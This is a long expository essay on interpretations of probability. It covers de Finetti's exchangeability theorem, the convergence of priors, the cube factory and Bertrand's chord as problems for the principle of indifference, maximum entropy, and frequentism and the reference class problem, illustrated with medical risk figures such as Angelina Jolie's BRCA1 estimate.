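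Believers in chance may ask why anyone would judge the tosses exchangeable unless she thought that the coin and the way of tossing it stay the same, and therefore give heads the same chance each time. De Finetti can answer that she sees no difference between the tosses that she considers relevant. This answer is consistent, but it explains only her expectations. According to the theorem, anyone who judges the tosses exchangeable must be certain that the share of heads will settle down to some value, but the theorem, like the law of large numbers, does not explain why the share does so.

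### When different priors lead to the same opinion

The three Bayesians disagreed after twelve tosses, but more data would bring them closer. The table shows this for the first two, who have the uniform prior and the Beta(50, 50) prior, if three quarters of the tosses continue to land heads.

| Tosses | Heads | Credence in heads next, uniform prior | Credence in heads next, Beta(50, 50) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
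| 12 | 9 | 0.714 | 0.527 |
| 120 | 90 | 0.746 | 0.636 |
| 1,200 | 900 | 0.750 | 0.731 |
| 12,000 | 9,000 | 0.750 | 0.748 |

A Beta(a, b) prior acts like a + b imaginary tosses. The credence in heads on the next toss is (a + heads) / (a + b + tosses), so the real tosses outweigh the imaginary ones as they accumulate. The first prior counts for two tosses and the second for a hundred, so the second person's credence moves more slowly toward the observed frequency of heads.

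David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Two people may start with very different credences, but if they agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain that their predictions will converge as they see the same evidence. Statisticians say the priors wash out. Some Bayesians have used such theorems to explain how science can be objective even though each scientist begins with a personal prior.

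The condition about zeros matters because someone who is certain that θ is exactly 1/2 will still expect heads with credence 1/2 after 9,000 heads in 12,000 tosses. Someone who has ruled out every bias above 0.6 will move towards 0.6 and stay there. The theorem also relies on Kolmogorov's addition rule for infinitely many outcomes, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the theorem fails for some opinions that violate this rule. De Finetti rejected the rule, so his followers cannot simply assume that the theorem applies to their opinions.

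Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees agreement only about future observations. Suppose Ann and Ben cannot see the coin, which has a bias of either 3/4 or 1/4 towards heads, and rely on a witness who reports each toss. The witness either always tells the truth or always reports the opposite. Both start with credence 1/2 that the coin favours heads, but Ann has credence 0.9 that the witness is truthful and Ben only 0.1. If the witness reports one head, then by Bayes' theorem Ann's credence that the coin favours heads rises to 0.7 and Ben's falls to 0.3.

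More reports from the witness do not bring Ann and Ben closer to agreement about the coin. If three quarters of a very long series of reports are heads, then either the coin favours heads and the witness is truthful, or the coin favours tails and the witness lies. Ann ends up with a credence of about 0.9 in the first explanation, and Ben with 0.1, so they disagree about the coin more than ever, even though they agree perfectly about what the witness will report next.

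In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart show more generally that shared evidence can push ideally rational people further apart, and that even an infinite stream of it may not prevent this. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) finds that Bayesians considering several connected questions can move apart on all of them at once. Polarisation therefore does not require uncertainty about some side issue, such as the witness's honesty in this example, although earlier work had suggested that it does.

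Under the convergence theorem, a Bayesian will be certain of future agreement, which is a fact about her own credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* reports Gordon Belot's objection that under such theorems people have to be arrogant, because they must be fully confident of succeeding at tasks they typically fail at.

The washing out of priors also cannot guarantee that the ideal observer's credence is unique. The history she knows contains a limited number of tosses of any particular coin, so differences between rational priors could remain unless the dynamics fix the answer. Convergence makes agreement likely in practice for coins that people toss thousands of times, but it does not define a single probability for a coin that someone tosses twelve times and then melts down.

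### What the existence of probability would amount to

De Finetti's theorem is also central to the recent argument about his claim that probability does not exist. In a 2024 essay, reprinted in Scientific American as *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, Spiegelhalter points out that a forecaster's prediction of tomorrow's temperature can be compared with a thermometer reading, but that no instrument measures the true probability of rain. He also describes flipping a coin, looking at it and covering it up. Most people who said "50–50" before the flip hesitate and then say it again, although the outcome is now fixed and they just don't know it. Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin, to show that even their first answer depended on trusting him.

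Spiegelhalter does not think this makes probabilities arbitrary or useless. In a trial with more than 6,000 Covid patients in British hospitals, dexamethasone reduced the daily risk of death among those on ventilators by 29 per cent, with a p-value of 0.0001. The p-value assumes, among other things, that all patients in a group had the same probability of surviving 28 days, which is false. But the evidence was so strong that better assumptions would have made little difference, and the resulting change in treatment saved hundreds of thousands of lives. For him, the most persuasive reason to treat probabilities as if they were objective is the theorem on exchangeability, which implies that someone who considers events exchangeable should act as if objective chances were producing them, whether or not such chances exist.

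Costa is right that de Finetti did not regard probability as a useful fiction, but this damages Spiegelhalter's position less than it seems to. Spiegelhalter applies "as if" to chances, and de Finetti's own theorem justifies this. Costa is defending the status of credences, and Spiegelhalter does not say that anyone may ignore the rules for those.

Costa also groups de Finetti with Jaynes, but the two would disagree about the twelve tosses. Jaynes wanted people with the same information to agree, so he would count at most one of the credences 0.95, 0.72 and 0.56 as right for given background knowledge, while de Finetti could accept all three.

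In *Why probability probably doesn’t exist*, Gelman compares probability with straight lines, which allows for models that are false but testable. The angles of a triangle on the ground do not add up to exactly 180 degrees, because the Earth is not flat, but people can compare the predictions of flat geometry with their measurements and improve the model. The same is true of a model in which coin tosses are independent and have a constant bias. A long run of heads followed by a long run of tails would be a reason to abandon it.

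The comparison suits θ better than it suits a credence. If two surveyors measured the same angle with the same instruments and reported 71 degrees and 53 degrees, at least one would have made a mistake. Two Bayesians who saw the same twelve tosses had credences of 0.71 and 0.53 in heads on the next toss, and neither made a mistake in reasoning. One of Gelman's readers said that the real question is whether probability is something we learn about or something we construct. Both descriptions are partly true of the coin. People construct the credence of 0.71 from a prior and twelve tosses, but they can learn about the long-run share of heads, which does not depend on their priors.

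In *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026), the mathematician David Sumpter doubts that even this gives belief an objective target. He asks what a person's credence that a footballer will score with his next shot could be close to. The shot either goes in or does not, which gives 1 or 0. A figure such as 0.1 comes from choosing which similar shots to count, so comparing a credence with it means comparing one model with another. He argues that when two observers converge, they converge on what their model and the data pick out together. He also criticises de Finetti's denial of objective probability for assuming the same division between belief and a separate reality as the view de Finetti rejects. Sumpter's point is strong for football, where every shot differs from the last, but weaker for tosses of one coin, where few people would dispute which cases are similar.

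Spiegelhalter himself makes such an exception. Quantum events aside, he says that roulette wheels, dice, shuffled cards and spun coins may have a "pseudo-objective" probability even if their behaviour is essentially deterministic, because they are so complex that their long-run frequencies are predictable. This probability cannot be the ideal observer's credence, because that is 0 or 1 for a deterministic toss, however regular the frequencies are.

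## The cube factory and the search for one correct starting belief

The people who disagreed about the twelve coin tosses had different priors, and more tosses would have brought their beliefs closer together. Before the first toss, they have only their priors to go on. Objective Bayesians hope to pick the right prior by reason alone, and a puzzle about a factory shows how hard this is.

### One factory, three answers

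A factory makes cubes with sides of at most 1 metre, and we know nothing else about it. How confident should we be that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre? Half of the possible lengths are in that range, so 1/2 seems a natural answer. But these cubes also have faces of at most 1/4 of a square metre and volumes of at most 1/8 of a cubic metre, so the same reasoning gives 1/4 if we apply it to area and 1/8 if we apply it to volume.

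| Quantity over which we spread credence evenly | Full range | Range for the small cubes | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/8 | 1/8 |

The puzzle comes from *Indifference*, a chapter of Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), in which the cubes have sides of up to 2 centimetres. Rayo's lecture note for MIT OpenCourseWare uses a maximum of 1.

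All three answers rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give alternatives equal credence if we have no more reason to believe one than another. Laplace used it for his three urns, and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave it its name. It works well for the urns because they have one obvious list of alternatives, but the cubes have several, and an even spread over one list is uneven over the others. For example, someone who spreads her credence evenly over the possible lengths puts half of it on the smallest eighth of the possible volumes.

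Anyone who accepted all three answers would be open to a Dutch book. She would pay 50 cents for a one-dollar bet that the cube is small, and she would sell the same bet for 12.5 cents if it were described by volume.

Most writers have replied that such problems are badly posed, and that we need to know how the factory chooses its sizes. This is true, but van Fraassen points out that this reply abandons the principle, which was meant to give an answer when that kind of information is missing.

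Abandoning the principle of indifference completely is not attractive either. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. Without further evidence, it seems unreasonable to be confident that the gardener did it, and Schwarz asks what rule someone with that confidence breaks if not the principle of indifference.

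### Changing the units

Jaynes thought that people had applied the principle of indifference to events when they should have applied it to problems. He distrusted judgements that two events are equally probable. In his view, two people should assign the same probabilities if their problems are the same in every respect they know about.

Suppose one person measures the cubes in metres and another in feet. If neither knows anything about the factory's scale, their problems are the same, so their priors should have the same form. For a quantity that is always positive, only a log-uniform prior meets this requirement. It gives equal credence to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a side between 1 and 10 centimetres is as probable as one between 10 and 100.

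If the factory's smallest cube has a side of 10 centimetres, this prior gives the same answer for length and volume. The credence that the side is at most half a metre is log 5 / log 10, or 0.70. Calculated from volume, it is log 125 / log 1000, also 0.70, because cubing a number multiplies its logarithm by three and the threes cancel. Van Fraassen calls results of this kind a real success.

However, the answer depends on the size of the smallest cube. If its side is 1 centimetre, the credence rises to 0.85. The method fails for the original puzzle, which has no smallest cube. It would have to give the same credence to infinitely many ranges (0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1 and so on), so the total could not be 1.

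Even with fixed limits, log-uniform priors can give conflicting answers about a mixture of wine and water. Van Fraassen supposes that a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of liquid, with at least 1 of water and at least 1 of wine. Following a calculation by Peter Milne, he finds that a log-uniform prior over the amount of water gives a credence of 0.27 that at least half the liquid is water. The same kind of prior over the ratio of wine to water gives 0.5. The answers differ because the amount of wine is 10 minus the amount of water, and a log-uniform prior keeps its form under multiplication and powers but not under subtraction.

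Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, admitted he did not see how to apply his method to the wine and water problem. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no prior can satisfy all the symmetries at once.

### Bertrand's chord

Jaynes's main example was a problem that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with all three corners on the circle. Someone draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

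- If the distance from the circle's centre to the chord's midpoint is uniform, the answer is 1/2, because a chord is long enough exactly when its midpoint is within half a radius of the centre.
- If the two ends are uniform on the circumference, the answer is 1/3, because the second end has to fall on the third of the circumference opposite the first.
- If the midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the inner circle of half the radius has a quarter of the area.

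Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. The problem does not mention which way the observer faces, how big the circle is or exactly where it lies, so he argued that the answer cannot depend on any of these. Let R be the radius, and let f(r) be the probability density, per unit of area, for a midpoint at distance r from the centre. The direction the observer faces does not matter, so f depends only on r. The requirement that large and small circles receive the same treatment then leads to

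f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

for some positive number q, and the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q. Uniform distances correspond to q = 1 and uniform midpoints to q = 2, while uniform ends do not fit the formula at all. Finally, Jaynes imagined sliding the circle slightly to one side. The same straws now cut it in different chords, and the distribution keeps its form only if q = 1. The answer is therefore 1/2.

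Jaynes and Charles Tyler then tested the prediction by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle 5 inches across. The chord lengths from the 128 straws that hit the circle matched the predicted distribution very closely. Jaynes's explanation was that any other distribution would have to differ between neighbouring circles, and someone who can barely hit a circle lacks the skill to produce such differences. He did not think that ignorance makes events happen equally often.

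Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries can lead to Bertrand's other answers. Suppose someone throws a dart and draws the chord that has the dart at its midpoint. Sliding the circle now changes the chord but not its midpoint, whereas in Jaynes's version the straw stays where it is and the midpoint changes. Requiring that sliding makes no difference then gives q = 2 and an answer of 1/4. If someone instead uses a spinner to choose a point on the circumference and then a direction from that point, the symmetries give 1/3.

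Jaynes's equations therefore describe the tossing of straws, so it is unsurprising that the results of tossing straws matched them. His prediction was still good, but it depended on knowing how the chords would be made, which Bertrand had not specified. Louis Marinoff, in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, likewise considers the original question vague and treats clearly stated versions of it separately.

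When the physical process is clear, symmetry can rule out bad answers. In a problem posed by the French naturalist Buffon, a needle is dropped on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If the needle's angle is uniform, it crosses a line with probability 1/π, or 0.32, and experiments agree. One could instead assume that the distance the needle extends perpendicular to the lines is uniform, from one needle length in one direction to one needle length in the other, which gives 1/4. But this assumption cannot hold for every orientation of the lines, so anyone who thinks their orientation is irrelevant has to reject it. Van Fraassen accepts this reasoning but adds that whether real needles have this symmetry is an empirical question.

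### Maximum entropy and a loaded die

Jaynes had another method for people who have a little information. It uses entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced into information theory as a measure of uncertainty. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal. Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know, because any other would imply more confidence than the information supports.

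Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* includes his example from lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. Someone has tossed a die repeatedly and tells us only that the average was 4.5, not the 3.5 we would expect from a fair die. What probability should we give each face on the next toss?

Many distributions have an average of 4.5. One gives the faces 4 and 5 probability 1/2 each, but its entropy is only 1 bit, and it rules out the other four faces for no reason. Of these distributions, the one with the highest entropy makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face before it.

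| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Maximum entropy, average 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy of this distribution is 2.33, compared with 2.58 for a fair die.

The calculation assumes that we should expect future tosses to have the same average as past ones, which is sensible after a million tosses but not after two. A fair die averages 4.5 over two tosses one time in nine, so such a result doesn't justify concluding that a 6 is more than six times as probable as a 1. Unless we find a way to include the number of tosses, the method gives the same table of probabilities for an average of 4.5 after two tosses as after a million.

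Maximum entropy can also make learning impossible. A participant in the online discussion *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* gives the example of a reasoner who knows nothing about a series of coin tosses and applies maximum entropy to whole sequences. All sequences of a given length then get the same probability. Someone certain that the coin is fair would assign the same probabilities, so the reasoner, like that person, never learns from the tosses.

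The method also doesn't solve the puzzle of the cubes. If we know only the range, an even spread has the highest entropy, but we still have to choose whether to spread probability evenly over lengths, areas or volumes. Jaynes knew this, and for continuous quantities he first used symmetries to find a starting distribution, which brings back the difficulties with wine and chords.

### Williamson's objective Bayesianism

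In *Philosophies of Probability* (2005), Jon Williamson builds a general theory of rational credence on maximum entropy. He adds two norms to the rules of probability. The empirical norm requires credences to fit the evidence, and the logical norm requires them to be otherwise as non-committal as possible.

Suppose a penny looks symmetrical, which suggests a probability of 0.5 for heads. It has landed heads 47 times in 100 tosses, and the mint estimates that its pennies land heads 45 per cent of the time. The credence in heads should then lie between 0.45 and 0.5, according to the empirical norm. The logical norm narrows this to 0.5, the value in that range with the highest entropy.

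If the two norms conflict, the evidence takes priority. Williamson borrows an example from Jakob Bernoulli in which three ships leave port and one is wrecked. We might assign a credence of 1/3 to each ship being the wrecked one, but not if we remember that one of them was rotten and had an inexperienced captain.

For a finite list of possibilities, Williamson's norms determine exactly one set of credences. But those credences depend on the language someone uses to describe the possibilities. If her only word is "colourful", she gives a credence of 1/2 to a book not being colourful. If she has the words "red", "blue" and "green" instead, there are eight combinations of yes and no, and her credence that none of the three applies is 1/8. Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller proved that, under modest assumptions, any rule that avoids this dependence on language does no more than require credences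 to fit the evidence.

Williamson replies that a language contains knowledge about the world. People who live among many kinds of snow have reason to distinguish them, and a physicist who uses separate names for particles assumes they can be told apart. This is plausible for languages developed through long experience, but it does not help much with the factory, because everyone who asks about the cubes already has the words "length" and "volume".

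Infinite lists of alternatives are also a problem. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but under Kolmogorov's rule for infinite sums, infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either 0 or infinity. Some alternatives must therefore get more credence than others, even if the evidence does not favour them. Williamson accepts that this choice is subjective, and suggests that it hardly matters because there is no correct choice.

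He also admits that the logical norm is hard to justify. Scientists may want everyone to start from the same prior, but this could be a convention, like driving on the left. He prefers to argue from caution. If a patient has either flu or meningitis, and nothing favours one over the other, a doctor with a credence of 0 in meningitis might make a terrible mistake. This is a good argument against reckless priors such as a credence of 0, but it doesn't single out one prior as correct, because a doctor with a credence of 0.3 would also order the tests.

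### Many rational priors

Subjective Bayesians accept that there is no single correct prior. The strictest subjectivists require only coherence, so they do not object to the bettor who gives heads a credence of 0.99 before every toss of an ordinary coin. Others require credences to respect known frequencies but leave the rest to the individual. Both groups can accept 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 for the small cubes, as long as the person chooses one and keeps to it.

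This solves the puzzle of the factory but makes it harder to criticise people who refuse to learn. Schwarz imagines a world with 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. Someone who began by treating every pattern of black and white as equally probable would still think the next raven as likely to be white as black, and would give a probability of 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰ to the remaining 900 all being black. Most people would say she has made a mistake, but her beliefs are coherent.

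Schwarz thinks rational priors favour simple hypotheses, such as "all ravens are black". He draws on Ray Solomonoff, who measured the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the data it predicts. Detailed hypotheses that are equally simple get equal probability, so a version of the principle of indifference survives. But how simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used. Schwarz thinks one language must be privileged, but admits he does not know how to define it. He also finds it completely unclear what the approach implies for the cube factory.

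The raven example is a good reason to think some coherent priors are unreasonable, but it does not show that only one is reasonable, and none of these repairs has produced one that works for the cube factory.

### Probability as "subjectively objective"

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) tried to explain in *Probability is in the Mind* how probability can be in the mind without being a matter of choice. He describes a coin that we know is biased, though not in which direction. After someone tosses the coin and covers it, Yudkowsky gives heads a credence of 1/2, although he knows that the coin's long-run frequency of heads is not 1/2. A robot with sharp eyes might watch a toss and predict the result with 90 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky thinks there is no "real" probability for either observer to have.

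Yudkowsky also uses a card puzzle. A friend draws two cards from a set of four: the ace and two of hearts and the ace and two of spades. If she tells us that she has at least one ace, the probability that she has both is 1/5. If we instead ask whether she has the ace of spades and she says yes, the probability is 1/3. He takes this to show that the probability is not a property of the cards. But a frequentist gets the same two numbers by counting deals, since five of the six possible hands contain an ace and three contain the ace of spades. The puzzle shows that probabilities depend on what one takes as given, which both schools accept.

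One objection to the view that probability is in the mind is that people could then improve their chances by changing their minds. Yudkowsky's *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008) considers a lottery with a hundred million tickets. A person whose prior gave her ticket a 0.9 probability of winning would defend that number just as we defend one in a hundred million. We cannot refute her by watching the draw, because it shows only whether the ticket won. Yudkowsky then turns to the ten trillionth digit of π, which was unknown at the time and, unlike the lottery, has no repeated trials that might seem to settle the question.

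Yudkowsky compares probability to addition. A calculator working out 2 + 3 is computing a sum, not what calculators display, and a person estimating her chance of winning the lottery is thinking about the lottery balls, not her own brain. Her wishes do not enter the calculation, so the answer does not seem to be up to her. She can also judge other priors to be wrong, although she must use her own prior to do so. For this reason Yudkowsky calls probability "subjectively objective", and he holds that there is no probability without a mind and a prior.

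One commenter kept expecting the essay to reveal a solution but found only a very good description of the problem, which is a fair complaint. Yudkowsky explains why people cannot choose their credences at will, but his explanation applies equally to the woman who is 90 per cent sure of winning. Coherence constrains her somewhat, because she cannot give 0.9 to every ticket and must treat her own as special. But to say that she is wrong, and not just different from us, we need a standard for priors. Jaynes believed in such a standard, and the comparison with addition works only if he was right, because everyone who adds correctly gets the same sum.

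### The ideal observer's prior

The ideal observer knows far more than we do about the factory, its machines and every cube it has made. If the laws of nature fix the size of the next cube, her credence in each possible size is 0 or 1, whatever her prior. If the laws assign chances to the possible sizes, she can follow the Principal Principle and match her credences to those chances. The principle requires more than coherence, but many subjective Bayesians would accept it.

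But suppose the laws allow the next cube to have any side up to 1 metre and attach no chances to the sizes. Two observers could know the same laws and the same complete history and reason perfectly, yet one could have a credence of 1/2 that the side is at most half a metre and the other a credence of 1/8. They agree about D and H_t, but the definition's C(A | D and H_t) also depends on C, the credences they had before they knew anything, so the definition gives a single number only if there is one correct C. A participant in the online discussion *Bayesianism (Subjective or Objective)* (2018) makes the general point that the probabilities of a hypothetical ideal agent are only as objective as the description of the agent.

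Williamson defends a view close to the time-indexed version, in which the chance of an event is the credence one ought to have, given all the facts about the universe up to that time. Lewis objected that the evidence might come from unrepresentative samples, which would mislead the observer without affecting the chance. Williamson answers that the whole history of the universe probably contains many large samples. This answer is reasonable for coins, but less so for an isotope of which only five atoms have ever existed. An observer who had to work out its half-life from five decays would rely heavily on her prior. The ideal observer avoids this problem only because the definition also gives her the dynamics.

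Williamson also faces the objection that his account is circular, because he defines chances as credences, while his empirical norm seems to require people to match their credences to known chances. He proposes replacing the chances in the norm with evidence for them, such as symmetries, physical laws and frequencies, but concedes that it is hard to state exactly how this evidence should constrain credence.

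Rayo's lecture note describes a more modest position called localism. Localists accept that objective probability is just the perfectly rational agent's credence, but hold that it is well defined only in special cases where a principle of indifference can be applied without trouble. They can say that the lawless cube has no objective probability of being small, and that the definition should not give it one. To know where objective probabilities exist, they would still need to say which cases are free of trouble, and the colourful book example suggests that the principle can run into trouble even when there are only a few alternatives.

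## One patient's 87 per cent risk and the choice of comparison group

Unlike anyone reasoning about the cube factory, doctors usually have plenty of data, but they must decide which of it applies to a particular patient. In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie, then 37, announced that she had undergone a preventive double mastectomy, the removal of both breasts. She carried a faulty copy of the BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. After the operation it was under 5 per cent, according to DW's *Jolie has double mastectomy* (2013).

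*On Individual Risk*, by the statistician Philip Dawid (2014), traces the 87 per cent to the website of the testing company Myriad Genetics. The site gave people with a mutation in BRCA1 or the related gene BRCA2 a risk of "up to 87%" of developing breast cancer by the age of 70. This is the top of a range for a mixed group. KQED's *Why Angelina Jolie's 'Medical Choice' Is Likely Not Yours* pointed out that there are many BRCA mutations and that Jolie's figure applied to a specific one. Jolie wrote that the risk is different for each woman. If so, no group's figure can be right for every woman in it, and it is unclear what would make a figure right for any one woman.

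### Three kinds of frequency

In finite frequentism, the simplest frequentist view, the probability of an outcome is its actual frequency in a finite class. If 870 of 1,000 carriers develop breast cancer by the age of 70, the probability in that class is 0.87.

Hájek has published fifteen arguments against this view. The most damaging concerns a coin tossed once and then destroyed. Its frequency of heads is 0 or 1, so by this definition it was certain to land as it did. A coin tossed three times can have a probability of heads of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but not 1/2, and a coin never tossed has no probability at all. A frequentist could also count the tosses of other coins, but would have to say which coins are similar enough.

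The mathematician Richard von Mises avoided small numbers by defining probability for an endless series of results, which he called a collective. A collective has to meet two conditions:

- The relative frequency of each outcome approaches a limit. For any margin, however small, there is a point in the series after which the frequency always stays within that margin of the limit.
- The limit is the same in any part of the series that one could pick out by a rule that does not use the results of the trials it picks. This is the randomness condition.

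The series HTHTHT… meets the first condition, with a limit of 1/2, but not the second. The odd-numbered tosses are all heads, so a gambler who bet on heads only on those tosses would always win. Von Mises accepted that his definition does not apply to individuals. He thought it made no sense to speak of one person's probability of dying, however much we know about her health, so he would have said that Jolie's probability of getting cancer was undefined.

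One of Hájek's objections is that the limit depends on the order of the results. Someone could rearrange HTHTHT… into two heads, one tail, two heads, one tail and so on. Because neither heads nor tails would run out, every result would still appear exactly once, but the limiting frequency of heads would change from 1/2 to 2/3. Hájek imagines a coin tossed on a train that shuttles back and forth along a track. Two thirds of the results are heads when ordered by time, but half are when ordered from west to east.

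An example of Dawid's raises a different problem. An urn holds one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever. The share of red draws is sure to approach a limit, but before the first draw that limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two people who start with identical urns will therefore find different limits, perhaps 0.2 and 0.9. Each series almost certainly meets both of von Mises's conditions, yet most people would say that the probability of red on the first draw was 1/2 for both. The limit depends on how the draws turned out, so it is not a property the urn had at the start.

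Hypothetical frequentists define probability as the frequency that would occur if the trial were repeated often enough. A coin tossed once can then have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. The law of large numbers can't justify this definition without circularity. It implies that the share of heads in endless independent tosses of a fair coin approaches 1/2 with probability 1, but an endless run of heads is still possible. That run has probability 0, and so does every other particular endless sequence, including whichever one would occur. The law therefore implies only that the frequency would almost certainly be 1/2, and "almost certainly" is itself a statement about probability. Hájek also complains that frequentism was attractive because people can observe frequencies, whereas nobody can observe tosses that never happen.

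For Jolie, the hypothetical trials would be repetitions of her life. Similarly, when Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30 per cent chance of rain means, a woman in Athens said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them. Dawid finds the idea closer to science fiction than to science, but he thinks it can help people to picture a risk. One website shows a patient's "possible futures" as a set of symbols, some coloured red.

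### Vervoort's defence of frequencies

In *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026), the philosopher Louis Vervoort thinks such criticisms have unfairly discredited von Mises. Vervoort keeps the idea that only repeatable events with stable frequencies have probabilities, but drops the infinite series and the randomness condition. In his definition, an outcome has probability P, within a precision δ, if people can repeat the experiment under the same conditions and the outcome's frequency settles between P − δ and P + δ. Usually δ is about one divided by the square root of the number of trials, which gives 0.03 after 1,000 trials and 0.01 after 10,000.

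The conditions cover the object, how the trial begins and how someone observes the result. A die has a probability of showing a six only given a way of throwing it and a surface to land on, because glue on the table could change the frequencies. Vervoort also describes experiments in which oil droplets bounce across a vibrating film of oil. Physicists can measure how often a droplet passes through a given region, but only if the vibration, the droplet's size and the thickness of the liquids are within narrow ranges. Outside those ranges, the droplet may move erratically, without stable frequencies.

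Vervoort answers the train example by counting an experiment's results in the order they occur. His definition hardly needs this reply, because rearranging a finite series cannot change the overall share of heads. He answers the complaint about trials that never happen by saying that physicists talk this way all the time. They define the electric field at a point by the force that a small charge would experience if placed there.

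This comparison is only partly convincing. The laws of electromagnetism determine what the force on the charge would be, but if a coin's tosses are a matter of chance, no law determines how many of the next 1,000 would be heads. Vervoort treats the stability of frequencies as a very well confirmed fact about nature. That stability is a good reason to expect about 500 heads, but the frequency could still differ from the probability.

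It is also unclear whether Vervoort would count Jolie's 87 per cent as a probability. He doubts that the number of patients in a hospital division has stable frequencies, because a new vaccine, for example, could change them while someone is still collecting data. He calls such figures "quasi-probabilities". Counting how many women develop cancer by the age of 70 takes decades, and over that time women's lives and the methods of diagnosis also change.

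### Which group does a patient belong to?

Even if we accept that frequencies in well-defined groups are probabilities, a patient belongs to many groups at once. John Venn, an English logician who published *The Logic of Chance* in 1866, gave an example with made-up figures, in which nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira but nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Should we advise John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, to go?

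Hans Reichenbach later called this the problem of the reference class. He advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This does not help John Smith if there are statistics for Englishmen and for consumptives but none for consumptive Englishmen, since neither of the first two classes is part of the other.

The same thing happens with medical risks. Ruth is 52, exercises daily and does not drink. Her mother had breast cancer. All the figures in this table are invented.

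| Comparison group | Women | Cases within ten years | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adult women | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3.0% |
| Aged 50 to 59 | 20,000 | 800 | 4.0% |
| Aged 50 to 59, mother or sister had breast cancer | 2,000 | 160 | 8.0% |
| Aged 50 to 59, exercise daily and do not drink | 5,000 | 125 | 2.5% |
| Aged 50 to 59, with both the family history and the habits | 300 | 15 | 5.0% |
| The same, and had a first child before 25 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
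| Ruth alone | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0% or 100% |

Every row is a correct count of a group to which Ruth belongs. Nobody could have worked out the 5.0 per cent from the 8.0 and the 2.5, because it depends on how family history and habits interact. Rates from smaller groups are also less reliable. If the true rate among women who had a child before 25 were 5 per cent, a group of 40 would still contain three or more cases about a third of the time, so the rise to 7.5 per cent may be due to chance.

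Real risk calculators involve the same choices. Some medical guidelines recommend aggressive treatment if a tool from the US National Cancer Institute puts a woman's five-year risk above a certain threshold. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that the tool uses the number of a woman's first-degree relatives who have had breast cancer, but not how many first-degree relatives she has in total or how old the affected ones were when they fell ill. A woman with one sister, who had cancer at 35, therefore gets the same result as an otherwise similar woman with five sisters, one of whom had it at 80. Unlike the tool, a model by Claus, Risch and Thompson includes second-degree relatives such as aunts and grandmothers, so the two could put the same woman on different sides of a threshold.

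### A class of one

If the frequency settled down to a limit as we added more facts about Ruth, that limit would be what Dawid calls "deep" risk, the risk given everything there is to know about a person. He sees no clear reason why the frequency should settle, and the evidence would be hard to collect, because each new fact leaves fewer people who match, until only Ruth is left and the frequency is 0 or 1.

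In a deterministic world, the ideal observer would give the same answer, but for a different reason. The frequency in a class of one must be 0 or 1 whether or not the laws of nature determine the outcome, but the ideal observer's credence is 0 or 1 only if they do. If Ruth's cancer depended on chance events in her cells, that credence could be 0.3. The observer can also have her credence in advance, whereas the frequency is unknown until we see whether Ruth falls ill.

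Dawid suspects that people who ask about someone's risk never meant the question to be taken this far. He suggests that adding appropriate facts, at a more ordinary level of detail, might lead to a stable value between 0 and 1. He admits that this is vague, and that it might not work for patients even if it worked for coins.

Others have tried to keep the group's figure but widen its margin of error for an individual. Stephen Hart and colleagues, writing about tools that predict violence, described a card game in which the player wins unless the card is a diamond. For 100 deals, they put the player's success rate between 66 and 82 per cent, and for a single deal between 12 and 99 per cent. Dawid objects that the success rate in a single deal can only be 0 or 100 per cent, so the last interval does not describe anything. The probability of winning is still 75 per cent, which already includes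 the player's uncertainty about the card.

### Why Bayesians face the same choice

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that Bayesians also face this problem, even though they can assign a credence to a single event without putting it in any class. If they accept any coherent credence, they cannot fault a woman who reads the statistics on BRCA1 and settles on 0.02. If they tell her to match her credence to a frequency, they have to say which one. Ruth's credence that she will get cancer could be 0.08 given her family history, 0.025 given her habits and 0.05 given both. The rules of probability allow all three but don't determine which she should act on.

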